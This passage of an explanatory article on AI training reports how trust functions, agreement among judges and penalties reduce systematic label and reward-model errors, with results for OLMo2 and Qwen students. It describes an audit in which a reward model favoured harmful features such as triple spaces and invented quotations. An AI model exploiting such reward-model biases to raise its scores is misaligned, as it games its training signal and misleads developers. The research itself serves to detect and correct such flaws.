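| Training labels | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
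| Random selection of the teacher's labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Labels on which two weak teachers agreed | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

For OLMo2-13B, the trust function recovered 96% of the improvement that correct labels gave, compared with 12% for a random selection. In five of eight combinations of teacher and student, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those with correct labels, and in one they were better.

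The advantage was smaller in mathematics. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen3-8B improved from 18.9% to 26.6% when trained on labels chosen by trust, to 26.0% on labels chosen at random, and to 27.4% on correct labels. The improvement from randomly chosen labels is hard to interpret because some Qwen models also improve with random rewards, as described earlier.

The method works only if the teacher's activations contain a sign that the answer may be wrong. A teacher that has learned a falsehood as firmly as a fact may have no such sign in its activations. The trust function transferred well to new questions in the same format but less well between formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. These tasks all have answers that researchers can check. For a comparison between two essays, someone would first have to decide which verdicts were correct, and the trust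 function could learn that person's biases.

### Judges with different weaknesses

Using several kinds of judge could remove a systematic error if the judges' errors fall on different items. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 20% of comparisons, and a developer keeps only the labels on which they agree. If their errors are independent, 5.9% of the remaining labels are wrong. If they share errors on 10% of all comparisons and make their other errors independently, 13.5% are wrong. If they make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 20%.

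The experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues provide a small test of this. Training OLMo2-13B only on labels on which two weak teachers agreed raised its accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over training on a random selection of labels. The same filter lowered accuracy by about one point for the three largest Qwen students. Selecting for agreement may have left mostly easy questions, from which a capable student has less to learn, or the teachers may have shared too many errors.

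Different judges may still make the same mistakes, as Goel and colleagues found for capable language models. A program that runs code and a person who reads it probably share fewer mistakes than two language models do. If a case has a single right verdict and two such judges disagree on it, at least one is wrong, so the case is worth checking carefully. But to find out how often they make the same mistake, a developer needs some clean labels on cases where they agree.

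### Which remedies need the bias to be named?

A penalty requires a developer to name the bias in advance, measure it in each answer, and decide how much of its effect on the score is legitimate. Retraining on counterfactual pairs also requires naming the bias, because someone has to write or request answers with the unwanted feature. ABC-Align, trust functions and varied judges don't require this, but ABC-Align needs labels that are free of the bias, trust functions need a set of answers known to be right or wrong, and varied judges need to make errors that don't coincide.

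A partly automatic search can help identify and name biases. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of the reward model they used in their length-penalty experiment. Wang and colleagues, who ran the audit, rewrote answers to add particular features while keeping the length the same. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured ten that another language model judged to make answers worse, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. Such a search can reveal biases that a developer wouldn't think of, but it misses any that the reward model and the judge share.

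Naming an error and penalizing it works best when the error follows a short rule. No penalty can cover all the facts that raters fail to check, because the developer would have to know those facts already. To reduce those errors, someone has to look up the answers to at least some of the questions, then use them either to correct the other labels or to learn which labels to trust.
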